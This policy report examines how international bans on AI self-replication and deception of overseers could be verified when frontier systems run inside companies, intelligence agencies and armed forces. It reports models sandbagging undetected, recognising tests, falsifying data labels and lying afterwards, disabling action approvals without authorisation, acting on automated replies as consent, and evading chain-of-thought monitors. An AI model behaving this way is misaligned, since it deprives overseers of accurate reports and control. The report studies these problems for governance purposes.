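# Verifying bans on AI behavior inside laboratories, intelligence agencies and armed forces

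## Bans on AI behavior and the closed settings where frontier systems run

A ban on AI behavior is a rule that an AI system must not act in a certain way, whoever runs it and for whatever purpose. Scientists, former heads of state and advocacy groups have asked governments to put such rules, which they usually call red lines, into an international agreement. Two common proposals would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without permission and from deceiving the people who oversee them. Both are hard to police because frontier systems, the most capable at any given time, tend to run in closed settings. Companies often use them internally first, and sometimes only internally, while governments run some on classified networks. States that join a ban but distrust each other's governments will want some way to judge whether the others are complying, a process called verification.

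### Three kinds of ban

"Red line" is a loose term, and people use it for three different sorts of rule.

A *use ban* prohibits certain uses of AI systems. One example is the proposed prohibition on weapons that kill without human control. Governments have discussed it in Geneva for well over a decade, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

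A *behavior ban* applies to an AI system's own conduct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight fellow members of a council on the future of AI give an example in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text, must not spy on people through their webcams, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. The rule applies whether or not any human wanted the spying.

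A *capability ban* is stricter because it prohibits systems that are able to do a certain thing, even if they never do it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes one, perhaps unintentionally. Under the heading of AI behaviors, it proposes to prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A system that could copy itself without authorization but never did would break that rule, but it would comply with the version that Russell and his colleagues wrote for the World Economic Forum, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

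What an inspector has to look for depends on whether a ban covers an AI system's capabilities, its behavior or its use. The inspector can in principle check a capability ban by testing the system in a laboratory. Checking a behavior ban requires knowing what the system did every time it ran, and checking a use ban requires knowing what people ordered it to do.

Russell and his colleagues expect governments to enforce use bans as they normally enforce rules on human conduct, with penalties after the fact. For behavior bans, Russell and his colleagues also want design requirements that developers would have to meet before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, goes further, though its views are not the OECD's. It argues that developers should prove in advance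 that a system will not cross a red line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before starting it up. It says the developers of today's language models probably cannot do this. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and people keep finding prompts that get round its safeguards. The article concludes that developers should change the technology. Until somebody does, a behavior ban has to rest largely on records of what systems have actually done.

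### Replication and deception

*Autonomous replication* is an AI system copying itself, or starting more running copies, without human approval. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, plus the software that runs them. A system could replicate by copying that file to another machine and starting it there. It could also start more sessions of itself on the machines it already uses, without any file leaving the building.

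The OECD contributors think replication is one of the easier behaviors to define, because it consists of identifiable actions with identifiable outcomes. They contrast it with "power-seeking", where a drafter has to decide whether to count a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power for a harmless goal. Like the Global Call's organizers, they include self-improvement in their definition of replication, although a system can copy itself without improving. Both definitions depend heavily on whether a human approved the act. Companies routinely start and stop copies of their own models, and forbidden replication may look exactly like this routine work except that no person authorized it.

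*Deception of overseers* means that an AI system misleads the people or tools monitoring it about what it does or can do. An agent might report that it ran a set of tests when it skipped them, or perform badly on purpose in an examination of its hacking skills so that its developers restrict it less. AI deception in general is broader and includes systems passing themselves off as human, which several of the published lists prohibit to protect the public. A rule against deceiving overseers helps them notice when any of the other rules is broken. The Global Call's signatories write that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", but their sample red lines include none against deceiving overseers. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, includes both deception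 and replication and places the burden of proof on developers.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call went public on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits run it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, a former head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

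The organizers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their target for 2026 was more modest than the headline. They wanted either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement by a group of willing states launching negotiations. For enforcement they propose a treaty, national regulators that can license and audit, and an international technical body that would check systems independently.

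By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines, and neither of the two openings had come about. The closest they came was "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. The endorsers asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

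Three days later the Global Call's two organizers and a third group published a follow-up, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Their first demand was now a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. They still urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, convened by the French president. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control among other risks, and to publishing the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits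 and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA considered the declaration weak.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In effect, he named a new deadline about a year after the Global Call's. The same week, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian resolution on AI, which mainly concerns wider access to the technology. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the drafters expressly excluded military uses, and the full Assembly takes up the text in December.

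Political differences between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, explain part of this. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation. But it also describes proposals for red lines around nuclear command that experts from the two countries have published jointly.

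### Who runs a system and who keeps the records

To run a model, someone loads its weights onto specialized chips, usually in a data center, and feeds it inputs. The model returns text, or commands if engineers have connected it to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a file system. The software around the model can log the instructions it received, its replies, each command, which chips were busy and what traffic left the network. The company, agency or armed force that runs the system is its *operator*. The operator holds these records and decides how much to log, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The operator may not be the developer. A government agency can run a company's model on the agency's own machines, and the company may then see none of the logs.

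When a company sells access to a model, people outside the company also have some evidence of how it behaves. Customers see its replies, academics test it for faults, and website owners may notice an agent misbehaving on their sites. Most of this evidence doesn't exist when a model has no outside users.

*Internal deployment* means using an AI system only within the organization that built it. The users are the company's staff and, increasingly, its AI agents, which write code, run experiments and pass tasks to other agents. An internally deployed system can be newer than anything on sale, and it may work close to the weights, chips and passwords it would need to replicate. AI Safety Connect and its partners want an independent authority to make developers demonstrate that internally deployed systems meet safety requirements too. They object that companies today "set, measure, and judge their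 own limits".

*Classified deployment* means running an AI system on government networks whose existence, use or records are secret by law. An intelligence agency might use such a system to sort intercepted messages or look for weaknesses in foreign software. If the system misbehaves, officials who notice may commit a crime by telling an outsider.

Armed forces work under the same secrecy, with the further complication that deception and break-ins are part of their work. A ban on deceiving overseers would prohibit a military system from misleading its own commander but not an enemy's radar operators, so an outsider who caught the system in a lie would have to know who was supposed to oversee it before calling the lie a violation. Some drafters explicitly provide for military use. Russell and his colleagues allow a possible exception for regulated military applications in their proposed ban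 on physical attacks on humans, but not in their proposed ban on self-replication.

Suppliers sometimes try to limit government use of their systems by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that barred the use of its systems for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the company declined to lift those limits, which the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite as a sign of momentum. Such limits restrict how the customer uses the systems, but a foreign government has no standing to enforce them and cannot see whether the customer honors them.

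### Two nuclear models of verification

Advocates of red lines often cite nuclear agreements as proof that hostile states can check each other. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on their experience in nuclear policy and observe that people who use this analogy tend to conflate two quite different practices.

One is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Panda and McKeon call intra-state verification. Its inspectors check whether a country's civilian nuclear program is civilian. They mainly try to detect, in good time, any diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. A state that refuses these checks, or that the inspectors catch violating them, is in noncompliance.

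The other practice is arms control, or inter-state verification. The parties to an agreement, ideally a binding treaty, check each other against a protocol they have negotiated, for instance a ceiling on the number of weapons or a ban on testing them. The form of these checks varies widely. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they were extremely intrusive. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. For the ban on nuclear tests, states rely on a network of remote monitoring stations and don't need to inspect each other's factories.

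IAEA-style inspection and arms control verification suit different closed settings. The Global Call's organizers would model their technical body on the IAEA and have it check systems "from any company or country". The comparison is reasonable for a company's in-house systems, because the work is civilian, the premises are known, and the national government can compel access. It fits intelligence agencies and armies less well, because the IAEA's core job is to confirm that a civilian program really is civilian, and their programs are acknowledged to be secret or military. Arms control, which allows access only on terms that each side has agreed to, is the nearer precedent for them.

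Panda and McKeon add that, despite the technical limits, the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that states build an initial, incomplete verification system now, with legal authorities and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once there is political will. Both points depend on willing governments having something to inspect. Nuclear inspectors could examine uranium, missiles in containers and the shock of an explosion, whereas a ban on AI behavior concerns an event inside a computer.

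Suppose an AI agent on an agency's classified network starts an unapproved copy of itself, then tells its supervisors it has done nothing unusual. The agency might find a trace in its logs, if it kept them and someone reads them. The government on the other side of the treaty has no access to those logs and no physical object to inspect, such as a container it could X-ray, so it might see no sign that the ban had been broken.

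## Why a ban on behavior is hard to check from outside

The agent on the classified network, which copies itself and then tells its supervisors that nothing unusual happened, illustrates a general argument against behavior bans. The argument concludes that a rival, meaning a state that would be party to the ban but does not trust the operator's government, cannot verify it. It has four premises:

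1. What breaks a behavior ban is something a running system does, not an object that somebody owns.
2. The only people with direct evidence of what the system did are those who can watch it run or read its records.
3. In a closed setting, those people work for the party whose compliance is in question.
4. That party can stay silent, and whatever leaks out does not let an outsider tell a breach from permitted conduct.

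Whether premises 3 and 4 are true depends on disclosure laws, leaks and real incidents, which later sections examine. Premises 1 and 2, which concern how AI systems work and how governments word their rules, are mostly right. But premise 1 is false for some rules scientists have proposed, and premise 2 overstates how much the operator knows.

### Acts and objects

A violation of a ban on behavior can be over before an inspector arrives. If an AI system copies itself in breach of a ban, the violation lasts only the few minutes that the copying takes. By contrast, if a treaty allows each side a hundred missiles, an extra missile violates it for as long as it sits in its silo, so an inspector who arrives a year late can still count it.

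If an AI agent copies itself despite a ban, the copy is a file on a disk, and it uses chips and power while it runs. But nothing about the file itself is illegal. The operator probably has many identical files that its own engineers made, and it can delete any of them. The copy is a breach only because the agent made it, and the file contains no record of that. Deception leaves even less evidence. If an agent falsely writes in a log that it ran a set of tests, the entry looks like a true one, and a reader has to find out separately whether the tests ran.

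So premise 1 holds for rules about acts. But governments could instead forbid certain systems outright, an approach the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 partly took.

### What the Beijing wording would require

The five red lines in the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) include bans on both abilities and actions. Under the replication line, no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Under the deception line, no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely it is to cross the other lines, or whether it could. Under the power-seeking line, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

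Read literally, the replication and deception red lines ban capabilities, while the power-seeking line bans a behavior. An inspector would notice this difference immediately, but the signatories give no reason for it and may not have intended it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement of the statement, puts all three under a ban on developing systems that "can" do these things.

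To show that a system broke the ban on power-seeking, the inspector would need a record of what it did. He would then have to judge whether the gain in power was undue, and whether the system acted in order to get it. The OECD contributors suggest a definition that doesn't depend on purpose: an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That makes the judgment easier, but the inspector still needs the record.

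An inspector could check the replication line without a record of any act, by putting the system in a test environment, telling it to copy itself, and seeing how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, already does something close to this. Its RepliBench is a set of 20 tasks built around the skills a system would need to spread across the internet, including passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud provider, and keeping a copy running once it is installed. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks, with each model normally attempting each task ten times. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025.

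The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in reality. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. In the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers caution that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without prompting. They judged real-world success unlikely, but their findings cover only models released up to October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's September release, says that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. That skill could plausibly help with the stages where earlier models did worse.

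Applying the Beijing line to such results depends on what "able" means. If it means having the skills, the leading systems may already be close to breaking the rule, and a government that took the rule literally might have to stop using them. Setting up software on a rented server is ordinary engineering work, and customers want agents that can do it. If "able" means being able to succeed from where the system actually runs, compliance depends on the network connections, passwords and safeguards around it. The same weights could comply on a sealed machine but break the rule on one with internet access and a budget. An inspector would then have to examine the whole installation, and return whenever the operator changed it.

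On either reading, the inspector has something to test, so premise 1 is false of this rule. But the rule is testable because it forbids much more than the act that worried the scientists.

The deception line also contains the words "able to", but testing is much less useful there. The line covers only misunderstandings about the other red lines, so an agent that lied about running some routine software tests would not break it. It protects designers and regulators, but not an agency or army that runs somebody else's model. Because the line includes the word "consistently", an occasional successful deception doesn't count.

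To check compliance, testers would tell the system to hide a dangerous skill and then see whether they could find it anyway. If they find it, the system failed to deceive those testers on that occasion. If they find nothing, the system either lacks the skill or hid it successfully, and the testers can't tell which. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that models, including freely downloadable ones several generations behind the frontier, can deliberately and subtly underperform when told to. Testers could judge whether any of them can do it "consistently" only for deceptions they know about.

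### A copy that somebody approved

A ban on agents replicating without instruction raises a different difficulty, because a violation can look the same as permitted use. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check a large body of code and tells it to start forty more sessions of the same model to divide up the work. Another agent has the same job but no such instruction, and it starts forty sessions, as the first does. Both agents issue the same commands, load the same weights and use the same number of chips. Even if a rival obtained a list of every command and the activity of every chip, it could not tell which agent had broken the rule. The difference is the instruction, which may be in a chat message, a work ticket or a standing policy.

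The operator can usually tell the cases apart if it keeps the instructions alongside the commands. But it also controls the file of instructions and could add an instruction afterwards.

Approval is often vaguer than in this example, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. The company replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and let Astra complete the last step of each in a simulated workspace. In one, the user had asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Astra set up the helper, but it also enabled every action available through its connections and turned off approval for individual actions, which nobody had authorized. OpenAI rated this as severity 3 on a scale that ends at 4.

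Approval may not come from a human. In Codex's auto-review feature, a second AI model decides whether certain commands are safe to run. If an operator used something similar for requests to start new sessions, the logs would show that each copy had been approved, but only a reader who knew the software would realize that no person had approved it.

The UK AI Security Institute found another variant when it tested Astra before release. It simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, with other AI models simulating the outside world. Astra often attacked targets outside the challenge. It asked the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, and 27% of the time it went ahead although the only replies were automated messages. In some of those cases, Astra noted in its reasoning that the replies were automated. Someone skimming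 the log would see a request, a reply and then the action, which looks a lot like consent.

The OECD contributors have a general method for reducing this sort of vagueness. Drafters identify conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then use case studies to shrink the gray area between. For replication, a person typing the command would be acceptable, and an agent starting a copy after a refusal would not. This would help the operator's own reviewers a good deal but do little for a rival, because the deciding evidence would still be a message inside the operator's systems.

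Governments could also redraft the rule so that a breach is recognizable from the copying itself. They could forbid AI systems to start copies of themselves even with approval, but operators whose agents routinely start other agents would resist. The Beijing wording, which requires human assistance as well as approval, suggests a milder version. If a person had to carry out one step of every copy, such as entering a key that the system doesn't hold, lawful copies would come with evidence that unlawful ones lacked. A rival would still need an agreed way to see that evidence, but it would no longer have to work out what somebody had meant by an instruction.

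### Who has direct evidence

Direct evidence here means having watched the act or holding a record made as it happened. Advocates of red lines largely accept that outsiders lack it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that independent auditors need access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims, and it leaves methods for one state to check another's claims to future research. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum want the forbidden conduct to be "well-defined and measurable", with monitoring tools that flag violations in real time. Those tools would run on the operator's machines, so mainly the operator could measure the conduct.

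Premise 2 is wrong about acts that reach outside the operator's site. Several of the British replication tasks involve a bank or a cloud provider, which keep their own records. An agent that rented a server for its copy would leave an account and a bill with the provider. Victims have evidence too, as Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, did when OpenAI's agents broke into it in 2026. But nobody outside witnesses a copy that starts on the operator's own machines, or a lie that an agent tells the operator's staff. On a network with no outside connection, nobody outside witnesses any breach.

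The people inside may not have seen the banned behavior either. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher on the Hugging Face break-in who said that agents generate too much activity for humans to monitor without more AI. OpenAI now runs an automated monitor over all of Astra's work that involves tools, and the monitor pages people who can stop the work. Because some overseers are themselves AI systems, deceiving them may mean that one model gets a false report past another without any human reading it.

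### When a deception succeeds

Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a test of its hacking skills, and the testers believe the score. Their employer could then honestly tell its treaty partners that it had found no deception, even though the model had deceived the testers.

An operator whose system has deceived its overseers may not know about the deception, may know and conceal it, or may know and report it. The table also includes the case of no deception, because a rival has to consider that too.

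| What happened | What the operator believes | What the rival hears |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | There was none | "None found" |
| Deception, and the operator does not know | There was none | "None found" |
| Deception, and the operator knows and conceals it | There was one | "None found" |
| Deception, and the operator knows and reports it | There was one | A report of it |

If an operator knows that its system deceives and hides the deception, an employee could reveal it, and an inspector with access to the records could find it. If the operator does not know, employees have nothing to reveal, and an inspector would help only by being better than the operator at detecting deception in the operator's own system. That would be difficult for a foreign inspector on a short visit.

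Penalties can also make a ban harder to check. If a treaty punished operators as harshly for reporting an AI's deception as for hiding it, they would have a reason to conceal what they found. They would also have a reason not to look hard, because an operator that doesn't look can truthfully say it found nothing.

How often operators miss what their models are doing depends on how good their detection is. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It used an automated monitor to look for reasoning in which a model expressed an intention to do badly, and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The institute adds that models may have been sandbagging in ways its monitor could not detect.

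It had reason to say so, because it had also tested such detection on models told to sandbag. The testers used monitors, which read what a model writes, and probes, which are small programs trained to recognize signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. On small models the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complicated task, both became less accurate. This seems to be partly because models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and these look much like deliberate ones.

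### Systems that recognize a test

Developers mostly test for deception by staging situations in which a system could gain by deceiving. The results are informative only if the system would behave the same way in real work, which is doubtful if it can tell that the situation is staged.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a measurement of how often a model's written reasoning included a remark that it seemed to be in a test of honesty. OpenAI described the work further in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a stage of training in which it learned by trial and reward to solve problems, before any safety training. In staged tests of honesty, the rate of such remarks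 rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tests of this kind. On ordinary tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI found that the remarks affected the model's behavior. Covert misbehavior increased when they deleted the remarks from the model's reasoning and let it continue, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, describes the experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) and concludes that test results are now much less informative than they were. When a model mentions the test in a fifth of the samples, he questions how far anyone can trust the rest.

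A further result in the OpenAI post shows that even a developer with full access may be unable to tell why a model's behavior has improved. In one staged test, an agent records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and has a motive to falsify them. At the end of the problem-solving stage, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples. By release, after safety training, this had fallen to 0.7%. But the share of samples with written reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write such reasoning down. They were still working on a way to tell which.

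They also describe a hypothetical case in which a model works where data retention is sensitive, concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions, and behaves worse as a result. This could happen at an agency that keeps few records for the sake of secrecy.

Test recognition has become more common since then. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six staged settings. Astra showed awareness of a test in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one setting, a simulated research project, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterward, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a human. It falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Because the model recognized so many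 tests and the testers had so little time, Apollo told OpenAI that these low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

Even if a low measured rate is accurate, a breach becomes likely once a system runs often enough. If each run has a probability p of a breach, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, the chance over a thousand runs is about 82%. Even 20,000 runs without a breach show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below roughly 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. A rate just under that limit could produce about 150 breaches in a million similar runs.

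A heavily used system will almost certainly break a deception ban that has no threshold, and may do so without anyone noticing. The operator can estimate from tests how often this happens, if the system behaves in tests as it does at work, but can't tell from them which interactions were deceptive. This is a good reason to include a threshold, such as the word "consistently" in the Beijing statement. But compliance then depends on how often the system deceives, which is harder for a rival to observe than a single act.

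### Reasoning that is harder to read

Operators learn much of what they know about a system's conduct from its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes find a plan to mislead someone, but only as long as models write down the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The company compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating material, and the model had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and when they asked for certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. It could also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the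 UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way has grown about tenfold.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these results come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. Astra also seems to behave better than its predecessor. In the replay of 54,218 staff tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for serious misconduct for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

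The monitor that counted those flags relied on the chain of thought, however, so a model with less revealing reasoning might be flagged less often without behaving any better. Tests that judge only actions are better evidence. In one, OpenAI planted an off-limits shortcut in some very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. This suggests a real improvement, at least under test conditions, although Astra often considered in its reasoning that the problems might be deliberately impossible.

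Without readable reasoning, operators will probably remain able to detect unapproved copying for longer than they can detect deception. Starting a copy takes commands, which a monitor that sees only actions can pick out. OpenAI likewise expects action-only monitors to catch highly destructive behavior. But it says actions alone may not be enough in cases such as deliberate underperformance, because a lack of ability could produce the same poor result.

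Press reports linked Astra's less readable reasoning to a new design. OpenAI disputes this, saying it is quite confident that the design did not make the model better at controlling its reasoning. It is still looking for the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

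OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that he expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios. OpenAI writes that if later generations show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its present monitors' ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior. Operators would then more often not know whether their models had misbehaved, and a rival would have less reason to believe a report of "none found", even from an operator it considered honest.

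## What companies disclose about systems they run in-house

An operator that finds a violation can keep quiet about it, so a rival would like to hear from someone else. The third premise of the argument against behavior bans, that everyone with direct evidence is on the operator's side, is no longer entirely true of AI companies. California and the European Union require companies to report some things about systems they use only in-house, and New York will from January 2027. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside researchers study their unreleased systems.

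But a treaty binds states, not companies, so evidence about an American company's system has to leave the company and then reach a rival government. Most of these arrangements deal only with the first step. From Beijing's point of view, a company's confidential report to an American regulator is still held by the other side.

### How much AI companies use their own systems

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at a time on one platform inside the company. The figure doesn't include agents running elsewhere. At that scale, an inspector enforcing a ban on unapproved copying would have to find any session that an agent started without permission among tens of thousands that the staff wanted.

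Companies also publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, but these are harder to interpret. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both figures may be correct, because the second counts only code accepted into Anthropic's codebase. But outsiders can't tell from them whether AI use rose or fell between the two statements.

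In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) gave the first full account of why this matters. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, and they wrote before California or New York had passed laws on the subject. They predicted that companies would run their most advanced systems in-house first, might sell less of their best work in order to stay ahead, and might never release some systems. The most valuable use would probably be automating AI research, which could help a leading company extend its lead. They mainly feared that a company would unknowingly give this work to a system covertly pursuing its own goals.

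Stix and colleagues concluded that governance of in-house systems "appears absent", though they acknowledged that no public evidence showed how carefully companies scrutinize such systems. They wanted companies to write a system card, of the kind OpenAI later published for Astra, before using a model in-house, and to share critical information with staff who hold security clearances and with relevant government agencies. Rival states would not receive this information. Governments might offer companies energy and better security in return for these disclosures.

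### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, researchers Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined the main American and European rules and found that the rules mostly assume a company develops a product, assesses it and then sells it. In-house systems don't follow that sequence, which leaves three gaps in the rules.

One problem is that the scope of the laws is unclear. The California and New York laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so in-house use doesn't trigger the public report that a company must publish on release. Both laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A company running 30,000 agents could hardly deny that its use was extensive. The uncertainty matters more in the weeks when a new model moves from experiments into everyday work, because there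 may be no single day when anyone decides to put it into everyday use.

Assessments also go out of date. Companies keep products fairly stable because customers want that, but they can change an in-house system daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further on its own code and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system can do considerably more, but under the company's own criteria no single change was big enough to disclose. The company may also have split the system into several variants for different jobs. Outdated assessments are a serious weakness for a ban on replication, because compliance can depend on which tools and passwords a system has.

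The widest gap is that regulators cannot find out which in-house systems exist. Kwon and Casper show how even strong powers fail without this information, using the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. Its ban on deploying a system without complying applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody. A company could violate the bill by running a powerful system in-house for years, and officials would learn of it only if an employee spoke out or the company released the system. By contrast, American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing starts.

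A rival state is worse off than these regulators, because it cannot require a foreign company to disclose anything. It also cannot get a list of the models running in San Francisco from California's officials if they are unable to compile one.

### What the laws require

The table covers the three enacted sets of rules that Kwon and Casper analyze. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

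| Rules | What a company reports about in-house systems | Who receives it | Could a rival state read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | State officials, chiefly the Office of Emergency Services | No, apart from a yearly overview of incidents without names |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same quarterly summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours; registration of the company every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, unless an American authority passes it on |
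| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A high-level description of its safety procedures; serious incidents, even with a model it never releases | EU regulators | No, though to an American company the EU is itself a foreign authority |

Both state laws shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also require companies to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used in-house gets around its overseers. Any foreign government can read these frameworks, but they describe procedures rather than actual events, which are what a rival wants to know about.

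One item on California's list of critical safety incidents is close to one of the proposed bans. As signed, SB 53 requires a company to report a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The list also covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but it does not cover unapproved copying as such.

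Suppose an agent in a Californian data center starts forty sessions of itself without permission, and no one is hurt. The company probably has no incident to report. Its next quarterly summary may not mention the sessions either, because the summary covers risk assessments rather than individual events. If the agent also tells staff that it started none, the duty to report deception may apply, but only if the company discovers the lie and judges that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody outside the company checks its judgments, and Kwon and Casper note that neither state has a way to verify what companies submit.

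Even if a company reports that its model lied, state officials may forward the report only to other American authorities, such as the governor, the legislature and federal agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. A rival might learn that some company had reported a deceptive model, but not which company or model.

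Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could in principle compare a company's claims with its logs, which officials in California and New York do not do. But Illinois does not have to tell foreign governments what an auditor finds, so a rival government would have to rely on what the state or the company chose to publish.

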